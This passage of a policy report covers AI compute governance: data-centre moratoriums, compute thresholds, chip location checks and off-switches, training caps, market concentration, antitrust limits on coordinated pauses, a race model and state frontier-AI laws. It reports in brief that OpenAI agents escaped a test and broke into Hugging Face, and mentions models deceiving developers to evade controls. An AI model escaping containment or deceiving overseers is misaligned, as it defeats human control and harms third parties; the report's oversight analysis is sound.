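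The state pauses could matter more. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised one, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41% of planned American capacity. Suppose the pauses removed 41% of new American capacity, and that the United States would otherwise have received 72% of the world's new compute, its share since 2022. World additions would then fall by about 30%, a delay of four to five months at current growth. If half of the blocked projects moved elsewhere, the delay would be about two months. The effect would arrive late, because developers already have 58 gigawatts under construction, about 18 months of construction starts at the past year's pace.

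Two Republican legislators quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* expect blocked data centre projects to go to other states or overseas. Moving is easy when one county acts alone, but other places are adding restrictions too. Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest data centres, and Denmark has passed a law that could put data centres last in the queue for electricity, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

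#### The Texas grid as a lever

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. ERCOT stopped its first group study of large users the same day and paused connection approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Few AI policy measures have taken effect so quickly. Abbott could act without a new law because he had authority over the grid's regulators, and a 2025 statute had already set connection rules for large users. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, that statute requires developers to disclose duplicate requests and put up money before ERCOT studies a project.

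The threat of losing a connection also led developers to share information. Some had ignored an earlier state survey, but 95% of the projects in the audit answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). When ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six were willing.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power or to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. A separate freeze on environmental permits lasted only from September to mid-November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

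### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold imposes legal duties on developers of models whose training took more than a set number of operations. It is narrower than a restriction on data centres, which affects video streaming and banking as well as AI training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law passed later that year, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

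The advantage of a threshold is that most companies can ignore it. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists will not come near 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can concentrate on a few rich developers, and a developer can estimate before training whether the rules will apply.

But any fixed threshold goes out of date. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (50 times the European threshold), and the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. As compute gets cheaper, more developers far behind the frontier exceed the threshold. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years. A threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing models that have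 a specific dangerous ability.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around ever-larger training runs fit poorly once models gain ability from inference-time computing, or "reasoning" at length before they answer. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations may match one above the European threshold if it works on each question for a hundred times as long, but its training total stays the same. California narrows the gap by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but no count of training compute includes the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

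Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a larger one, or adding parameters to a model after its first training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these loopholes and adds that European and American regulators have relied on developers' own compute figures and have had no independent technical way to check them.

European regulators can partly remedy this by applying the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities, but they first have to know about the model. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of inference compute, data and new algorithms. A threshold works best when officials use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to determine what the developers must do.

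### Rules built into chips

Some proposals would build the rules into the chips themselves, so that a chip could prove where it is, count its own operations or stop working without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling compute and finds that the most ambitious are the least ready:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections |
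| Near-term engineering | Software location checks, registries of chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, licence-based off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments |

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

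Brass and Aarne estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key, so a software update might be enough for chips in use today. Smugglers could refuse the update, but if a chip stopped responding, the seller would at least know where to start investigating. Location checks would not stop Chinese firms from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are in a permitted location.

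The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on export-controlled chips. That deadline is plausible for a software check but would be far too short for a reliable off-switch. In one off-switch design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each need a regular cryptographic licence to keep working. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype. Existing secure hardware on processors also has a poor record, since researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version.

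#### How fast a mandate would spread

Suppose a law requires every AI chip sold after a certain date to have some mechanism. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in use, the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. After *n* years, the chips that predate the law make up (1 ÷ 2.5)^*n* of all compute, so:

share of compute that complies = 1 − 0.4^*n*

Sales growth could slow, however, and electricity is one reason to expect it to. At the start of the mandate, the old stock equals about 1.67 times the previous year's sales (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on). The table shows how compliance would spread if sales then grew more slowly, stopped growing or fell.

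| Yearly change in sales after the mandate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| Grow 1.5-fold | 47% | 69% | 88% |
| Stay flat | 38% | 55% | 71% |
| Fall by half | 23% | 31% | 36% |

Compliant chips would provide most of the world's compute within two years even if sales stayed flat. They would remain in the minority for long only if sales collapsed.

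Past generations of chips took longer to fall below half of total compute. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's older generations fall below half of the company's total about four years after their introduction, with compute growing 2.3-fold a year. But those four years include the time when Nvidia was still selling the older chips, whereas a mandate on every chip would end sales of the old kind on a fixed date. If the mandate covered only new designs, compliant chips would spread more slowly because manufacturers could keep selling exempt ones.

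Aarne and colleagues estimated that chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If sales keep growing, a mandate on all new chips would spread them in less than four years. Most of the delay would come from designing the mechanism and getting governments to require it. Governments could shorten that delay by paying for the engineering before they pass a law.

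Even a small exempt share could be a lot of compute. If the mandate began in 2027, it would exempt about 50 million H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times what a developer would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Those chips would gradually become less useful for training the newest models, but they would still be more than enough to train a less advanced model with one dangerous ability.

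### Caps and licences on large training runs

Thresholds usually require a developer to report or assess a model. Licensing would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run, and a cap would forbid runs above a set size. Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a worldwide system in which chips stop automatically at a fixed number of operations. Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill would instead stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

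A licence for large training runs would let officials require safety measures before a dangerous model exists, when there are no copies to steal and no customers relying on it. A cap on compute would give safety researchers more time, and if it applied to every lab, none would fall behind the others by slowing down. Few companies train models at this scale, and regulators could check them using billing records and inspections already available.

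A cap on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Holding training runs at their present size would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms, so progress would continue at about 40% of its former speed on a logarithmic scale. That estimate assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before. They might improve more slowly if researchers could not test ideas in larger models, or faster if the cap led them to look for efficiencies. Labs could also use their spare chips to let models reason for longer, which a limit on training would not restrict.

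The losses depend partly on how long the limit lasts. Hospitals and software companies would keep the models they have and could run more copies of them on the growing stock of chips, but they would miss improvements that might include better drugs or defences against hackers. Labs that raised money on the promise of stronger models would lose most directly. Licence applications would be harder for a new developer than for a company with a large legal department.

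Moving a training run abroad is easier than moving a company. At peak speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Real runs fall short of peak speed and need several times as many chips, but a site of 100 or 200 megawatts could hold them. An American law could cover American companies wherever they train, and the United States could use export licences to restrict foreign sites. Relocation would therefore be a greater threat to a cap in a country without that control over chips.

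The cap would be harder to enforce if it had to hold capabilities at a fixed level, because regulators would need to lower it by about two-thirds each year to offset better algorithms. A cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall in three years to about 2 × 10²⁵, which around 2,000 H100s can perform in two months at peak speed. Such a cluster draws only a few megawatts, and inspectors would have to find it among thousands of ordinary data centres.

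## Market concentration in chips, cloud and models

A licence or cap on large training runs is workable partly because so few companies can afford such runs. Most of the supply chain behind them is at least as concentrated:

| Layer | Leading firms | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 70% of revenue in 2025, and more at the most advanced level |
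| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together in 2025, over half of it SK Hynix |
| AI chips | Nvidia, Google | Nvidia's output in 2026 is about three times Google's by computing power |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% together at the end of 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% of revenue in late 2025 |
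| Language models sold to businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% of spending in 2025 |

The chip market is changing fastest. Nvidia's share of over 90% in 2024 was of graphics chips only, which excludes Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. Nvidia's expected output for the year averages just under 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Google has therefore become a serious second source of AI compute without any involvement from competition authorities.

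Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have weakened Nvidia's position by strengthening Google's. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. TSMC makes both companies' chips, and both need the same scarce memory, so chip manufacturing and memory supply are as concentrated as before.

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data miss some owners and smaller chip designers. OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. The five labs with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's supply, so the hyperscalers could turn to other customers if they fell out with a lab. The hyperscalers also have some power over Nvidia, since its four or five largest customers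 provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

The model figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% of business spending on language models and Anthropic had 12%. Three firms dominate this market, but none has a secure lead. Newcomers can still enter, but they need a great deal of money. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, and within three years it was among the five labs with the most compute.

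### Why large firms stay large

The main reason is that developing a model costs the same however many people use it:

cost per user = development cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

Suppose development costs $10 billion a year, serving one subscriber costs $40 and every firm charges $60.

| Subscribers | Development cost per subscriber | Total cost per subscriber | Yearly profit |
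|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10 | $50 | $10 billion |
| 500 million | $20 | $60 | 0 |
| 100 million | $100 | $140 | −$8 billion |

A newcomer with an equally good model and 100 million subscribers would lose $8 billion a year. But if it could reproduce last year's best model for $1 billion, it would break even at 50 million subscribers. High development costs therefore protect firms at the frontier much better than those selling older capabilities.

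In chipmaking, experience matters as much as money, because making chips in large numbers teaches engineers to avoid defects. Suppose a silicon wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 large chips. An experienced plant that gets 48 working chips from it spends about $417 per working chip, while a new plant that gets 30 spends about $667. The new plant has to sell at a loss until it catches up, while the experienced one keeps improving.

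Software ties customers to Nvidia. Programmers have written AI code for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting much of that code. If the move costs $100 million and cuts a company's chip bill by 10%, a company that spends $10 billion on chips saves $1 billion, but one that spends $200 million saves only $20 million, less than the cost of moving. This helps explain why the largest buyers were the first to use alternatives.

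Cloud companies have also bought stakes in the labs. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. A January 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, found that such deals can require a lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. This gives the lab compute it could not otherwise afford and returns part of the investor's money as revenue.

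*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists control over computing, data, models and distribution as ways established firms can hold back smaller ones. Distribution is easy to overlook, but a company that already supplies a billion people with a phone, browser or word processor can put its own assistant in front of them at almost no cost.

### What competition law has achieved

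Merger control has worked best when authorities acted before a deal closed. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later.

AI companies have since found ways to combine without a conventional merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission dropped the case for lack of jurisdiction, while the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the deal fell under merger rules and then cleared it. The FTC has been examining whether companies must notify it of such deals, but American authorities have not challenged one. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that it had no power to review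 Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger.

Regulators' inquiries into cloud services have mostly led to further investigations. The CMA investigated the British market for 22 months and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of it and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. In July 2025 it recommended a further investigation of both companies. The European Commission opened its own investigations of their cloud businesses that November.

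Legislation had a quicker effect on one narrow problem, the fees that cloud companies charged customers to move their data out. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped the fees for departing customers in early 2024, before the law applied. The benefit is probably small, because customers who leave still have to rebuild their software.

The American cases against Google have gone furthest, and judges have twice declined to break the company up. In September 2025, a court that had found Google's search monopoly illegal barred the company from exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. The ruling came almost five years after the government sued, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that both sides' appeals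 are still pending. In a second case, over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026 to make Google sell its ad exchange. She instead ordered Google to work with rival systems and let publishers export their data, under six years of monitoring.

The advertising case took more than three and a half years to reach a remedy. At the growth rate since 2024, quarterly additions of AI compute would increase more than 25-fold in that time. The ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini may be the most useful result for AI, because it applies to a market that is still forming.

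Rules that require companies to make their products work together have a poor record so far. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission has issued 56 formal interoperability requests to a single mobile platform, and according to Mayer Brown none has produced a working technical solution. In June 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from favouring their own products. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) objects that it would also restrict practices users find helpful. The bill covers only those five companies, so it would not directly restrict Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic.

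A 1956 antitrust settlement had a much larger effect. It made the telephone monopoly AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without charge. Corrigan cites research finding that innovation building on those patents outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. He also notes that historians credit the settlement with helping to create the American chip industry. The settlement worked because engineers outside AT&T could use the patents. A similar order against ASML would achieve less, because much of what its rivals lack is the experience of its engineers and suppliers.

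### Public compute and open models

Governments can also try to reduce concentration by building public supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Each chip is roughly equivalent to one H100. A private data centre that draws a gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s, so JUPITER has about 3% of the capacity of one such site, and Isambard-AI has less than 1%.

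In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The fund would pay for little more than half the computing equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre, so the plan depends on substantial private investment.

Machines on this scale are useful for research and for training models well behind the frontier. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model released in 2025, with more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took roughly 80 times as many. A government would have needed more than five JUPITERs to own 1% of the compute that sellers added worldwide in 2025.

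Support for open-weight models costs less and could affect prices more. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build open models for science. Private companies have produced the strongest open models without such help. If those models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a leading lab can charge a premium only for its last four months of progress. But running an open model still takes computing power, so part of what customers save on the model goes to cloud companies and chipmakers.

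### Where a remedy could work in time

Contracts and default settings are the easiest things for authorities to change. A court can forbid an exclusive deal with a single order, and the labs have already shown they can use several clouds at once. Authorities could get results within two or three years by banning terms that tie a lab to its investor's cloud, provided they did not begin with another long inquiry.

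Chip design will probably become less concentrated without government help, but only among companies big enough to pay for their own chips and software. A remedy that made it easier to run CUDA programs on other chips would help smaller buyers, but it would not increase the total supply of chips while memory and packaging are scarce.

A new memory or processor plant takes several years to build and longer to match the output of an established one. Entering lithography is even harder, because a new company would have to repeat decades of work with specialised suppliers. Breaking up ASML would not create a competitor either, because neither half could make lithography machines alone. For the rest of this decade, governments can regulate these firms or subsidise alternatives, but they cannot expect competitors to replace them.

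### Should governments want less concentration?

Supervision is easier when there are few firms, because qualified inspectors are scarce. If each lab needs 20 full-time inspectors, five labs need 100 and fifty need 1,000. Agreements also become harder to check as more labs join. If every lab wants to verify every other, five labs form 10 pairs and twenty form 190.

Corrigan answers that a few firms building similar models will share the same weaknesses and blind spots. He also argues that dominant companies may withhold inventions that threaten their business, as AT&T did with the answering machine. For someone who wants AI to advance more slowly, this second point favours concentration, although the inventions a monopolist withholds to protect its profits are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

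A more serious worry is that a few very rich companies will shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Economists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to protect established firms instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's safety proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug maker could complete it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new firms and that open models are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear.

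Anthropic has since given Congress a draft bill, so the charge can be tested against a specific proposal. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A start-up would be exempt. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue for a developer earning just over $500 million and 0.2% for one earning $10 billion. The burden would therefore be heaviest for a medium-sized lab trying to catch up.

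The draft would also override some state laws and prevent every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. To suspend one, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These provisions would limit what governments could do to Anthropic. They are better evidence of a company shaping the rules in its own interest than the supposed threat to start-ups is, though the testing and reporting duties would be real constraints on Anthropic.

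Governments can use different policies for each layer. More competition among cloud providers would make supervision only slightly harder, because inspectors could still find the data centres. The drawbacks of competition are harder to avoid with frontier models, since each additional lab needs supervising and adds to the pressure on the others to move fast. Publishing a model's weights reduces regulators' control further, because they cannot recall the weights.

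### When labs want to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day. Six days later, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

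The relevant American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the risk depends on its design:

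- A lab that pauses by its own decision runs little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- Labs that each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who can trigger pauses, have a better defence than labs that contract with one another. One lab's failed test could still stop another lab's product, however.
- A formal pact with commitments, checks and penalties carries the most risk.

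The features that would make a pause credible would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and states and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve the agreement.

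The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and public support for a rival's essay may not be enough. They may also struggle to show harm. A federal judge recently dismissed a consumer case against Google because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. People who say they were denied better AI models could face the same problem.

Fear of antitrust lawsuits seems to affect even modest cooperation between AI labs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The forum's director said that members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation by Chinese labs, but not how to counter it. The article calls antitrust a central obstacle, though its authors helped develop a bill on the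 subject and concede that commercial and personal rivalries also matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since taken steps against distillation, so the law does not stop a lab from acting alone.

Antitrust officials are sceptical that labs need an exemption from antitrust law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

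#### Guidance or an exemption

The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by August 2026. In July the Justice Department relaunched a programme in which companies can request a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan. A month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The letters take months to obtain and do not bind private plaintiffs.

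Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance. One reason they gave was that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

The government has done both before. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and 20 months later Congress enacted an exemption. But technical warnings about attacks are much less sensitive than release dates, so this precedent fits information-sharing between labs better than it fits a pause.

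In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026). The bill would let companies agree to delay the training or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a cartel. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

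The exemption would give companies only limited protection, because a company that was sued would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose in court. If a pause also saved the company billions of dollars in training costs, plaintiffs could readily argue that saving money was part of its purpose. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in a draft of the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

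Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at set danger thresholds, but considers it unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law would also bind labs that had refused to join a voluntary pause.

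## What pushes labs to move fast, and what law can do about it

No government has yet passed a law that makes every developer stop at set danger thresholds, so governments that want more caution have to change labs' incentives through fines, lawsuits, public contracts or approval of company restructurings. How much these measures can achieve depends partly on how strongly competition rewards labs for taking less care.

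### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled AI development as a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is the hostility between them. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
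- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- μ is the importance of ability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, a weak team can easily catch up by taking risks.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

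If two fully hostile teams with μ = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team can reason the same way, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Neither then gains by changing its safety level. A further cut to 0.4, for example, would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half the payoff it would have had if both had chosen complete safety.

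For any number of teams, the level at which they stop is:

safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
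| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

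More surprisingly, the risk rises when every team's capability is public, because the leader can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the teams are fully hostile to each other, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of just 0.2. This is a reason not to make labs publish how far ahead they are, although it does not count against making them publish their precautions.

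Today's leading labs are closely matched and publish their test results, so the model predicts that they would take hardly any precautions. They take more than that, which means either that winning is worth less than the model assumes or that something outside the model restrains them.

### Pressures the model leaves out

In the model, labs race only once, and the race ends in success or disaster. Real labs release new AI systems every few months and usually survive their failures, so an accident can change how they behave before a worse one happens.

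Financial commitments make it harder for a lab to pause training. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. If Anthropic paid the full amount over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week. During a pause it could use some of the chips to serve customers, but it would still need revenue growth to cover the bill, and investors expect that growth to come from better models. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would add owners who never agreed to trade profit for safety.

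Staff can push a lab to speed up or slow down. Some researchers who want to work on the strongest model may leave a lab that has stopped building one, while others resign because their employer is moving too fast.

Lab leaders' belief in their own caution is harder to recognise as a pressure than money, but it may matter as much. If each lab's leaders think they are more careful than their rivals, they have a safety reason to hurry, because they expect a rival's victory to end badly. In the model, this moves *e* towards 1 even though nobody wishes anyone harm.

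Customers only partly restrain labs. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but it has no reason to pay extra for a lab to contain an experimental model the bank will never use. If that model escapes and attacks an unrelated company's servers, the harm falls on that company.

Governments also have a financial interest in labs moving fast. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. A state that regulates these labs strictly therefore puts part of its budget at risk.

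### The duties in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

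New York uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and both laws put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

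The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and in the powers of the agency that receives the reports. New York's terms are in the State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
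| Summarise risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, in confidence | Every three months, in confidence |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day |
| Agency can add reporting duties | No | Yes |

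New York gives this work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services and charges the large developers for the cost, so the office does not have to compete with schools and roads for money. Some countries pay for bank supervision the same way.

Requiring labs to follow their own frameworks makes their voluntary promises legally binding. But neither law sets a minimum standard for those promises, and a California lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rewards labs for making weak or vague promises, which are harder to break.

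SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, with most categories requiring death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but nobody was hurt. The incident might still count under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception showed that catastrophe had become materially more likely. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. New York made a similar cut to its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

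### How much a fine matters

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is about $95,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes' revenue, and New York's $3 million equals about half an hour's. A Californian court would have to impose the maximum fine for 500 violations to take 1% of OpenAI's revenue for a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $1.5 billion for OpenAI.

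The American fines are also small compared with the cost of precautions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the July break-in adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. For a training run with $1 billion in compute costs, that is $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum fine, so a lab that cared only about the fine would skip the monitoring.

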